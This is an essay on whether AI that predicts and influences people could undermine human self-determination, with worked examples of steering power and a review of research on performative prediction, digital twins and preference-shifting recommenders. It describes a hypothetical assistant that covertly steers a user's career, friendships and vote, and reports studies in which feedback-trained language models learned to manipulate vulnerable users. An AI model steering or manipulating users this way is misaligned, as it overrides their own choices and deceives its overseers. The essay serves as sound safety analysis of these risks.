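# Could AI that predicts and influences people end human self-determination?

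## What would it mean to lose self-determination to AI?

People have self-determination when what happens in their lives or their society depends on their own considered choices. Conquest, slavery and dictatorship have taken it from many people, at least partly by force. In recent years, public bodies, philosophers and AI developers have raised the possibility that artificial intelligence might end it without force. If an AI could predict how a person would respond to each thing it might say, show or offer, it could pick the one that would produce a given result. People would still make choices, but someone or something else would decide what they chose.

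Suppose Ruth, a 26-year-old chemistry teacher, runs most of her day through an AI assistant that reads her messages, sorts her news and keeps her calendar. The company behind it has a deal with an insurance firm that needs analysts. From several years of conversations, the assistant predicts that Ruth would ignore the job on an ordinary weekday but would apply if she saw a former classmate's cheerful post about working there on a Sunday night after a bad week at school. It holds the post until then. It also puts some friends' invitations at the top of her inbox and delays others by a day, and within a year she has a different circle of friends. Before a local election, it predicts that she will vote for one candidate if she reads mostly about the hospital and for the other if she reads mostly about rents, so it shows her mostly stories about the hospital. Everything it shows her is true,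 nobody threatens her, and she could say no at any point. When people ask why she changed career, she gives sensible and sincere reasons. But if the company had wanted her to stay in teaching and vote for the other candidate, the assistant would have shown her different items, and she would have done so for equally sensible reasons.

The Council of Europe's *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2019) described the ingredients of this case. It warned that machine learning tools, whether held by public bodies or private firms, could increasingly predict choices and also "alter an anticipated course of action", though it acknowledged that the effects were underexplored. Two years later Eisikovits and Feldman, of the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, wrote in The Conversation that human rights rest on the idea that people are unpredictable and self-governing.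 They asked whether institutions would keep protecting those rights once people became easy to predict. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, went further in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), asking whether people might end up "puppeted" by AI systems that watch their every move and tell them what to do and say, in a life that is good in some sense but lacks freedom. He offered this as one of several scenarios from a brainstorm, not as a forecast. Ruth's case is subtler than his because nobody tells her what to do.

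### Governing oneself and getting one's way

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, the Greeks used the word "autonomy" for city-states that governed themselves and, with one exception, did not explicitly apply it to persons. Today it has a similar meaning for peoples and persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that when a people declares a right to live autonomously, its members reject outsiders' authority over the rules they live by. Someone who claims the same right over her career rejects anyone else's authority over it. Self-determination therefore means that a people's laws and general direction depend on what its members choose after thinking and arguing about them, and that an individual's work, friendships and vote depend on what she chooses after thinking about them.

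A people and its members can lose self-determination separately. A colonial governor might decide every law but leave families alone, and Ruth could lose control of her own life in a country whose elections work. But because people vote, individual losses can add up to a collective one. If the company steers enough voters as it steers Ruth, election results will follow its choices, even though every ballot is secret and every count honest.

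Unlike a people, a person cannot help treating her own judgement as final, because even to follow someone else's advice she must judge that she should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her to a political leader who holds office but has no real power. Ruth may be in that position. Nothing happens to her career until she signs the contract, but it is unclear how much power signing gives her. Philosophers widely agree that brainwashing and addiction undermine self-government, but they have no consensus on why. Influence alone cannot be the reason, since everyone constantly responds to circumstances they did not choose.

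Self-determination is different from getting what one wants. Ruth may well like insurance better than teaching, and people who decide entirely for themselves sometimes pick careers they come to hate. Feeling in control is also weak evidence of self-determination. *Agency engineering*, a 2022 post by Catalin Mitelut, who works in neuroscience, describes a "boiling frog" condition in which people feel in charge while someone else has engineered or selected most of their goals, leaving them only to work out how to reach those goals. An anxious person, on the other hand, may feel she has no control over decisions that are in fact her own.

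Self-determination is also different from having many options. A viewer who only watches what appears on the first screen gains little control from a catalogue of ten thousand films, and a nun who has vowed to give up most of her options may have decided more about her life than the viewer has about his. Eisikovits and Feldman make a related point about recommendation engines, which search a wider range than any person could and then offer what resembles that person's past choices. People can therefore see a narrower range of films even as the catalogue grows.

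### From predicting to steering

A prediction is an estimate of what someone will do. A barista who starts making a regular customer's flat white as she walks in has predicted her order, but the customer can still ask for tea. Influence is any change one party makes in another's beliefs, wishes, options or circumstances that alters what the other does. If a neighbour mentions that the bridge is closed and a driver therefore takes a longer route, the neighbour has influenced the driver, even if the neighbour predicted nothing.

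The worry about AI comes from combining prediction with influence. A response model predicts what a person would do under each of several possible interventions, as well as what they would do if left alone. Parents build such models informally. A parent might predict that their daughter will refuse if told to put her coat on, but will take the red coat if asked whether she wants the red one or the blue one. Steering means using a response model to choose an intervention so that a person makes the choice the influencer wants. The parent is steering if they ask about the colours to get her to wear a coat in the rain.

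Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. Here it means influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement, as when an estate agent invents a rival buyer to hurry a sale. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an influential account by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum that equates manipulation with hidden influence. This account fits misdirection well, but it leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which people also call manipulation even though they are hard to miss.

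Steering may or may not be manipulative. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. A surgeon who thinks the operation is best, and knows how the wording affects patients' choices, must still describe the risk somehow. Defenders of such nudges point out that some framing is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that a man on a crowded subway car cannot help bumping other passengers, but this does not excuse him if he deliberately bumps a rival out of the door on the way to a job interview.

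The distinction matters because Ruth's assistant told no lies. If deception were the only danger, a strict rule of truthfulness would remove it. The Council of Europe's description of unacceptable manipulation is broad enough to cover her case, because it includes anything that encroaches on the independence of a person's decisions, as well as subliminal influence and the exploitation of biases. But a definition cannot settle the disputed question of whether honest steering does encroach on that independence.

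### The argument in five premises

1. AI will predict accurately how people respond to what they see, hear and receive as offers.
2. AI, or those who run it, will control much of what people see and which offers reach them.
3. Accurate prediction and this control together let AI, or those who run it, settle what people choose.
4. A choice that AI settles in this way is not self-determined in the sense that matters.
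5. This condition could become general and lasting.

If all five hold, AI could end human self-determination while people remain alive, well and busy choosing.

Researchers can test the claim about prediction by measuring how accurately a system forecasts individuals' responses to different interventions, on choices that matter to them. Correctly forecasting that Ruth will still be teaching next year doesn't show that a system could forecast her reaction to a post on a Sunday night. A good record of guessing which film people will watch next is also weak evidence of the accuracy required. The most useful tests would assign interventions at random and compare forecasts made beforehand with what people did.

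Control depends on markets, laws and habits, including how much of people's news and advice passes through AI systems, how many firms run those systems, and how easily a user can get a second opinion. DataEthics' *Cannes Declaration on the Sovereignty of the Mind* warns against letting the cognitive autonomy of whole populations depend on "a handful of gatekeepers". The number of gatekeepers matters. If Ruth relied equally on two assistants whose owners wanted different things, neither owner could count on getting what they wanted.

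An influencer settles a choice when he can get whichever result he picks, across a fairly wide range, from nearly everyone he tries it on. Showing that prediction and control together can do this takes more than evidence that messages persuade. An advertisement that wins over three people in a hundred may greatly increase a company's sales without settling what a typical customer does. Experiments on persuasion are relevant evidence, and so would be a detailed account of how small influences add up over months.

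Showing that a choice settled in this way is not self-determined takes philosophical argument, because no experiment could establish it. The obvious difficulty is that Ruth's decision did make a difference. Her career depends counterfactually on her choice, since she would still be teaching if she had turned the job down. It also depends in this way on the company's choice. Anyone who defends the argument has to explain why the company's influence over the result undermines Ruth's, and why a wise friend who knew her equally well would not undermine it. They also have to answer compatibilists, who hold that a choice can be free even if prior causes determined it, and so would not object merely because Ruth's choice had causes.

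Institutions and incentives determine whether a loss of self-determination would spread from some people to most, and whether those people would keep the means and the wish to regain it. Direct evidence is scarcest here because the claim concerns a society that does not exist yet. But the question is whether AI could end self-determination, so a yes requires only a real possibility.

The argument needs all its premises to hold, so someone who gives each a probability of 0.8, given the ones before it, should give the conclusion a probability of about 0.33. If the premises held only for some kinds of decisions, the loss would be partial. For example, if AI came to steer votes reliably but had little influence on whom people marry, a people might lose its collective self-determination while most of its members kept much of their individual self-determination.

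### How this differs from extinction, takeover and coercion

Extinction leaves nobody to govern themselves. In the scenario here everyone may be healthier and richer than before.

An AI takeover comes closer to a loss of self-determination. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power and asks whether people would then lose their ability to affect what happens. A takeover by force would be visible because someone new would be giving the orders, whereas steering people can leave every human official in place. The two are not always easy to distinguish. Amodei thinks it is possible that surveillance and propaganda alone could be enough to take over a country, with no clear moment at which anyone would see what was happening and respond.

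*Manipulation in politics* (Noggle, 2021) treats manipulation, persuasion, coercion and physical force as forms of power that are difficult to tell apart. Coercion works by threat, so its targets normally know about it and stop complying once the threat is gone. Steering people requires no threat, though a ruler might want to use both. Amodei expects that much more powerful versions of today's models, able to "model and influence" people over months or years, could keep a population loyal under repression that most populations would rebel against.

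The most closely related concern is delegation. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* describes AI becoming much better than people at making decisions, so that most decisions go to AI and people lose control of the future. Under delegation, Ruth's assistant would choose her career, whereas in the case above she chooses it herself. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines "loss of human agency and autonomy" broadly enough to include delegation and any AI decision that diminishes human control. The possible results it lists include people feeling disempowered, becoming unable to shape a fulfilling life, and suffering enfeeblement, which is the loss of skill, knowledge or will to act that follows from relying on AI. A study that looked for people who feel disempowered would miss Ruth, because she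 feels fine.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws a more useful distinction. It uses "loss of control" only for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, and treats effects on people's ability to make informed choices and act on them as a separate risk. Ruth's assistant is entirely under control, because it does what the company built it to do.

### Who might do the steering

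None of the five premises specifies who picks the outcome. Amodei worries most about governments, first the Chinese Communist Party and then democracies with strong AI. Many people already worry that the Party could use TikTok to direct propaganda at children, and he thinks a personal AI agent that gets to know someone over years and uses that knowledge to shape their opinions would be far more powerful. He ranks AI companies lower. They lack a state's legitimacy and machinery, but some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, and he says they could use their products to brainwash them. He acknowledges that this is awkward to say as the head of an AI company. Even if a company never used this power, its users would be under what political philosophers call domination, meaning that the company could interfere in their choices at will.

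A hostile AI, with goals its makers never intended, would similarly benefit from steering people, since those who cooperate for their own reasons don't have to be forced. *Agency engineering* suggests that such a system might steer people through culture and social movements as well as individually.

It is harder to see how an assistant whose makers mean well could produce the same result. In a 2023 post, Mitelut and co-authors argued that AI aligned with human intent may still reshape that intent, and in *Position* (2024), Mitelut and colleagues hold that truthfulness does not remove the problem. In the post's example, people ask an AI to solve cancer or social inequality, and their sense of what counts as an acceptable solution shifts along the way. If they then approve the result, it is unclear whether they approve because the solution is good or because the process changed their values.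 One reader replied that a truly aligned AI would protect people from this warping, so the danger lies in an almost-aligned AI that people mistake for an aligned one. Mitelut answered that intentions come largely from the society around a person, and that a society full of AI will shape them whatever the designers intend.

That answer is not enough, because schools and printing presses also changed what people wanted, and few would conclude that literate populations cannot govern themselves. The assistant would differ in that it would choose among possible changes in Ruth by forecasting where each would lead. An assistant trained to maximise how satisfied its users say they are a year later would do this. If it forecast that Ruth would report more satisfaction in insurance than in teaching, it would hold the same post for the same Sunday night, even if nobody at the company had any view about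 her career.

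## How could prediction and influence together settle a person's choice?

An assistant that could perfectly forecast what Ruth would do if left alone would not gain any power over her just by knowing it. If the company wanted her to work in insurance and the assistant forecast that she would go on teaching, the company would only learn in advance that she wouldn't switch. An assistant that could show Ruth anything, but had no idea how she would react, might put her off insurance as easily as win her over.

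### Three messages

Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to go to an open evening at the insurance firm, and she has a 50% chance of going if the assistant shows her nothing about it. The assistant has three true items it could show her. An article about salaries would lower the chance to 20%, because she hates the idea of leaving teaching for money. A description of the firm's training would leave it at 50%, and her former classmate's post would raise it to 80%.

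Steering power over an option is the highest probability of that option under any available message, minus its probability with no message. For an option $A$ and messages $m$:

$$\text{steering power over } A = \max_{m} P(A \mid m) - P(A \mid \text{no message})$$

Here that is 0.8 − 0.5, or 30 percentage points. How many of those points the assistant gains depends on its response model. If it picks a message at random, the chance that Ruth goes is the average of 20%, 50% and 80%, which is 50%, the same as it would have been anyway. With a perfect response model, it always picks the post, and the chance is 80%. If it picks the best message 70% of the time and each of the other two 15% of the time, the chance is 0.7 × 80% + 0.15 × 50% + 0.15 × 20% = 66.5%. So a fairly mediocre model is enough for a bit more than half of the available gain.

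If every message left the chance of attending at 50%, steering power would be zero, and no amount of forecasting skill would help. Steering power would also be zero for someone who would attend whatever message she saw, even though her choice is perfectly predictable.

Average effects can hide steering power completely. Suppose two of Ruth's colleagues also have a 50% chance of going, but react differently to the same items:

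| Chance of going after seeing | Salaries | Training | Classmate's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Tom | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Aisha | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A firm that tested each item on a large group made up equally of Ruths, Toms and Aishas would find no average effect, and might conclude that its messages were useless. If it knew which item suited each person, it would get 80% of the group to come. Weak average effects therefore don't rule out strong influence over individuals, although real people may differ much less than these three.

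"No message" can be hard to define. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) measures an AI's influence against what would have happened if it had done nothing, but a news feed has to put something at the top. One way around this is to compare the best message with the worst, which for Ruth gives a gap of 60 points. This gap is also a better measure of the power to settle a choice, because it reflects the assistant's ability to get either result. But the assistant still can't settle Ruth's choice, since one time in five she would do the opposite of what it was aiming for.

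Successful steering also tends to make people easier to predict. Before the assistant does anything, Ruth is as likely to go to the open evening as not, so a guess about her choice will be right only half the time. Once the assistant reliably shows her the post, anyone who knows the assistant's goal can guess that she will go and be right 80% of the time. Partly successful steering can make a person harder to predict, for example by raising their chance of going from 10% to 50%. But as steering approaches complete success, the choice becomes almost certain, whatever the person would have done otherwise. A company may therefore predict its customers very accurately because it knows them well or because it is steering them.

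### A run of choices

A career usually depends on more than one decision. Suppose that Ruth faces three in a row: whether to go to the open evening, whether to take a short course, and whether to accept a job, which the firm will offer her in any case. Each yes raises her chance of saying yes to every later decision by 10 percentage points, because she has met people at the firm and put time into it, and each no lowers that chance by the same amount. If nobody influenced her, she would still take the job half the time.

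Now suppose the assistant's model improves as it watches her reactions, so that it finds the best message 70% of the time for the open evening, 90% for the course and every time for the job. The chance that she goes to the open evening is 66.5%, as before. The chance that she takes the course is 85.5% if she went and 65.5% if she didn't. She says yes to both about 57% of the time, and the best message then makes her certain to take the job. Across all the paths, she takes it 89% of the time, even though no single message adds more than 30 percentage points. If the company wanted her to stay in teaching, the same procedure would keep her there 89% of the time.

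The numbers are invented, but there is some evidence for the assumption that earlier choices carry over to later ones. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. People also persisted with failing projects because they had already invested in them. Someone split evenly between two careers may well show the first effect. But if Ruth started to wonder why her classmate kept turning up in her feed, later messages would work less well than earlier ones.

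### What steering needs

An AI would first need a causal model of what changes a person's choice. People who read posts about insurance careers may be more likely to apply for insurance jobs, but many read them because they are already looking for a job. A model that learned only this correlation could predict applications from reading habits and still be useless for changing anyone's mind. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe a medical example. Pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk than other patients because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that treated them less aggressively because of this prediction would have harmed them.

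The most straightforward way for a platform to learn how its messages affect people is to vary them at random and see what happens. Its ordinary records may not be enough, according to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on forecasts that change what they forecast. If the platform always treats similar people alike, it may be unable to separate the effect of its treatment from the effect of what those people were already like.

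Steering a person also requires control over what reaches them, since a perfect model of their responses is useless to someone who cannot get the message through. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a related measure, performative power, which is the largest average change in people's behaviour or data that a firm could cause by any action open to it. In a simple economic model, it is greatest for a monopoly, increases when the firm can personalise, and falls to zero when two firms offer perfectly interchangeable services. AI assistants would not be interchangeable once one had several years of a user's conversations. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example, Google ranks a shopping site lower. The site can lose up to 66% of the clicks it would get in first position, but some visitors arrive by other routes or find it further down the page. On conservative assumptions, Google could influence about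 30% of the site's traffic.

Without feedback on whether Ruth went to the open evening, a model cannot improve for her decision about the course, though feedback from similar people can partly replace hers. An influencer may also need less prediction if Ruth has come to depend so heavily on the assistant's advice that she follows it.

To steer a person over a series of choices, an AI has to keep pushing toward the same goal, or its pushes cancel out. A weak push in a constant direction can eventually outweigh much stronger pushes in random directions. Suppose chance events shift a person's view by one unit a day in a random direction, while her AI assistant shifts it by a tenth of a unit, always in the same direction. After 100 days the assistant's total effect is about the size of a typical random drift, and after 10,000 days it is ten times as large. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete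 human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) found something similar in simulations of truthful AI systems that give recommendations and use no coercion. When the systems could affect people's values, they changed people's goals drastically even with 10 to 100 times less influence than other sources had. The simulated environments were very simple, so the results are evidence that the mechanism can work, but they don't measure how strongly it affects real people.

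### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The goal that has to stay the same can be a score, even one for accurate forecasting, rather than anyone's wish about Ruth. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) founded the study of this problem in machine learning with a paper also called *Performative Prediction*. In one of their examples, a bank that judges an applicant likely to default charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default.

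A simple mathematical example is a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose 70% of one group of users and 30% of another would click on an item if forecasts had no effect. The platform's response to its forecast raises a group's real click rate by 2 points for every 10 points the forecast is above 50%, and lowers it by 2 points for every 10 points below. If the platform forecasts 70% for the first group, 74% click. If it retrains its model on the new data and forecasts 74%, 74.8% click. With further retraining, the forecast and the click rate both settle at 75%.

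But a forecast of about 83% has a lower average squared error than one of 75%, even though only about 77% of the group then click. The higher forecast exaggerates, but it also makes the group's behaviour more one-sided and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of forecasting well "learning" and "steering", though they use "steering" to mean moving a whole population towards whatever suits the platform's objective.

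Ordinary retraining leads to the 75% forecast. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that keep learning from data they have influenced converge to stable points like this one. Such a system changes people, but it does not favour changes for making them easier to predict. Whether a system favours changes for that reason can depend on technical decisions unrelated to influence.

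Krueger and colleagues showed this with a toy news recommender scored only on how accurately it predicted clicks. In the toy world, showing users an article made them more interested in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. The researchers then added a training method that runs 20 versions of the recommender in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. A version whose users happened to become more predictable got a better score, so the method copied it. The extra drift appeared only in versions that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that better predictors are more likely to exploit the effect. The researchers built some drift into the toy world, so the experiment doesn't measure how much drift real feeds cause. But a company that tests several versions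 of a feed and keeps the one with the best metrics is selecting in a similar way.

A forecaster can also have several self-fulfilling forecasts to choose from. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers consult the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all turn out to be correct. Under the quadratic rule, a standard way to score forecasts, 10% and 90% have the same expected score, and both beat 60% because the outcome is more certain with either of them. A forecaster designed only to maximize its expected score would have no reason to prefer the forecast that would probably save the bank to the one that would probably ruin it.

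A system that aims for accuracy doesn't always gain by making people predictable. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can always efficiently find well-calibrated forecasts, however they affect people. Calibration means that events with a forecast of 70% happen 70% of the time. Yet a calibrated forecast can be useless. A forecast of 50% for everyone would be perfectly calibrated if it turned everyone's decision into a coin toss. The proof weakens the idea that good forecasting must make people more uniform. But calibration also makes steering harder to detect, because someone who sees only forecasts and outcomes may conclude that the system is just a great predictor.

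### Rewards for changing people

Developers reward many feeds and chatbots for clicks or approval rather than accurate forecasts. Carroll and colleagues model a system that can change the person whose approval it is rewarded for. In their example, Bob's feed can show him conspiracy theories. He would rate the first one −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates each later one +100. The sum of the ratings he gives at the time is above zero from the third one onwards, so a system that maximises that sum will make him a conspiracy theorist, even though he would have objected at the start. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement have roughly this objective. Such a system can learn by trial and error which items lead to more clicks later, so engineers don't have to build in a model of how people respond.

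Making the system plan less far ahead would protect Bob, because changing him loses more than it gains over one or two items. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a fairly broad class of cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will gain by changing a person if the changed person would give higher ratings on average. But a short-sighted system has an incentive to show clickbait, which wins clicks today and loses users' trust later. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring systems that plan further ahead.

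It also matters which version of Bob the system tries to please. If it judged by his original preferences, it would keep him away from conspiracy theories, but if he already believed in them when it learned his preferences, it would pull him back to them whenever he began to doubt. Judging by his final preferences would reward anything that gets him to approve in retrospect. Carroll and colleagues think the usual method of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers, is similar to this, and an assistant that maximised Ruth's reported satisfaction a year later would have the same flaw. A system could also try to leave people's preferences exactly as they would have been without it, but often the only way to guarantee this is to do nothing, and a tutor that did nothing would be useless. All eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare either encourage bad influence or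 are too cautious to be practical.

I think the problem goes beyond finding the right formula. A child might rate her first piano lesson at −100 and every later one at +100, and most people would be glad that someone got her through the first. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. As Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, changing the story without changing the numbers can make influence seem desirable, so we can't tell teaching from manipulation by the numbers alone.

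More recent work extends the problem but doesn't solve it. Kanwal and Tran propose that AI developers should aim to govern how preferences develop instead of treating them as fixed targets. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers populations whose values are changing, rather than a single user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for more personalised AI, but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives gradually become its users' preferences.

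Some evidence suggests that language models respond to these incentives. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models to win approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to target those users and behave well with the rest. Nobody told the models to manipulate users, but the users were simulated and the training rewarded their approval directly.

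Commercial developers often use a preference model instead, a second AI system trained to score replies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested whether one of these favoured replies that could disempower users. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies, generated several answers to each with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept the answer that the preference model scored highest. The model sometimes scored a potentially disempowering reply above an available alternative, but it did not strongly favour such replies, whereas raw user feedback had suggested that it would. A chatbot trained this way may therefore have a considerably weaker incentive to change people than one trained directly on its users' approval.

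## How accurately can AI predict what a person will choose?

An incentive to change people matters little if a system cannot forecast how they will react, and some forecasts are far harder than others. AI is already good at forecasting averages for groups, such as the share of teachers who would apply for jobs at an insurance company. It is also fairly good at forecasting a person's next choice in a task where it has seen many other people choose, such as which film Ruth will click on next. It is much less reliable about how a particular person will act in a new situation, such as whether Ruth would apply to a firm she had never heard of. Forecasting where she will be working in ten years is also hard. In the best-known attempt to forecast children's lives, hundreds of researchers did little better than guessing the average.

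### Groups and individuals

An accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with the score of a simple guess. Suppose 30% of teachers would apply for a job in insurance. A model that forecasts exactly 30% has a perfect score for the group, even if it cannot identify which teachers would apply. Labelling 30% of teachers as applicants at random would be right for about 58% of them. Predicting that nobody would apply would be right for about 70%, but it would not help a recruiter find applicants.

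Correlation measures whether people with higher forecasts also tend to give higher answers. A model that put everyone one point too high on a seven-point scale would have a perfect correlation even though every forecast was wrong. Researchers also compare a model's accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people repeat their answer 80% of the time when asked again two weeks later, and a model matches their original answers 72% of the time, its relative accuracy is 72/80, or 90%.

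AI models can predict the behaviour of groups well. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave AI models the plans for economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to forecast the effects. It used only studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations (a unit that compares an effect with how much people normally vary), compared with 0.082 when the average effect from the other studies was used as the forecast. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a model small enough to run on a laptop correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model that used demographics. A government that wanted to shift an election by a few points could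 use forecasts like these without knowing anything about any individual voter.

### The next choice in a familiar task

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model of the same name to predict individual choices in psychology experiments. Nature published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. The model is Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, trained further on transcripts of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Many of the experiments were simple games, such as choosing repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts.

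The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Before predicting each choice, it received the instructions and a record of everything the person had done so far. Converted from the researchers' logarithmic scores, its typical probability for the choice the person then made was about 64%, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for the original Llama. Centaur also did well when a game it had been trained on was given a new cover story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships. In a study of logical reasoning, a subject the researchers had left out of the training data, it gave people's actual responses a probability of only about 19%, compared with 15% for Llama.

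Predicting one move at a time can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a man eats lunch at the same café every weekday for six months, then switches to the one across the road for the next six. A model that always predicts the café he went to last time will be wrong only once that year, on the day he switched. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) tested whether Centaur had a similar weakness by letting it play games by itself. In one game, one slot machine paid out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 rounds. People normally change machines several rounds after the swap. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly towards the better machine, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama was worse at predicting choices one at a time, but its own play looked more like people's.

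Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play by itself and reported that it explored unfamiliar options much as people do. Namazova and colleagues used the same game and found that Centaur did not show the main human pattern of exploring more when more rounds are left, so whether it explores as people do is still in dispute.

For *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always choose option J. Centaur's predictions got worse, but they still beat those of the specialised psychological models on all four tasks. When the researchers left only the sequence of choices, Centaur still beat them on two. Some of its accuracy must therefore come from patterns in the choices themselves, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

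Other critics object that Centaur does not think like a person. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from a human's. But an assistant would not need to think like Ruth to predict her. The experiment with the instructions matters more for steering, because a forecast that would stay the same whatever the experimenter told people is useless for working out what to tell them.

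### Simulating particular people

A digital twin is a language model given a lot of information about one real person and used to predict how that person would answer questions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, without seeing the answers it had to predict.

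| Basis for the forecast | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of giving everyone the most common answer and people's own consistency. That is impressive, and demographics alone closed almost none of the gap. This comparison is more informative than relative accuracy, which was 85% in an earlier version of the study and is 92% when calculated the same way from the newest figures, because giving everyone the most common answer would already score 75% on that measure.

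The extra information did not help predict choices in the games, in which people decided how much money to share or whether to trust a partner. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from the simulations with the most information were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and when people played again, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulated players made choices closer to the ones that would earn the most money than real people did. After designing the study and collecting the data, three of the authors cofounded a company that develops such simulations.

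Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much worse results on a harder test. They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and preferences. The same people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including how likely they were to share a certain article or apply for a particular job. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is perfect. The same language model scored 0.746 when given only people's demographics and 0.734 when given no information about them. Random answers scored 0.629.

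The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart than demographics alone. Their answers had an average correlation of about 0.20 with the real people's answers, compared with 0.15 for demographics. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 is enough to pick which of two random people will give the higher answer about 56% of the time, which is far too inaccurate to predict Ruth's career.

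The interview study may have had better results because of the type of question it used. A stronger language model probably isn't the main reason, because Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and still found modest performance. Park and colleagues were mostly predicting established attitudes, while Peng and colleagues used new material. Park's interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Neither team tested this explanation directly, but twins seem to do best on questions close to what the person has already said.

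An assistant like Ruth's would have years of records of what she did, which neither team had. Park and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a model with a record of someone's everyday computer use can accurately predict their later behaviour. So the poor results for twins made from questionnaires don't rule out accurate twins made from records of behaviour.

### The course of a life

The Fragile Families Challenge, which published its results in 2020, drew on a study of thousands of American children born around 2000. Hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, from 12,942 pieces of information about each family collected by the time the child was nine. They could train their models on 2,121 children whose grades were known. The best model for grades scored 0.19 on children it had not seen, where 0 means predicting the average for everyone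 and 1 means a perfect prediction. Its typical error was only about 10% smaller than that from predicting the average. Predictions of the other outcomes were also poor, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes the winning model as hardly better than a simple baseline.

To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divided the error into two parts. If $Y$ is a child's grade, $X$ is everything on record about the child and $\hat{f}(X)$ is the forecast, then

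$$E\left[(Y-\hat{f}(X))^2\right] = E\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\right] + E\left[(E[Y \mid X]-\hat{f}(X))^2\right]$$

The variance term is irreducible error. It exists because children with identical records can get different grades, and no model that uses only those records can remove it. The other term is learning error, the distance between the forecast and the true average for children with that record.

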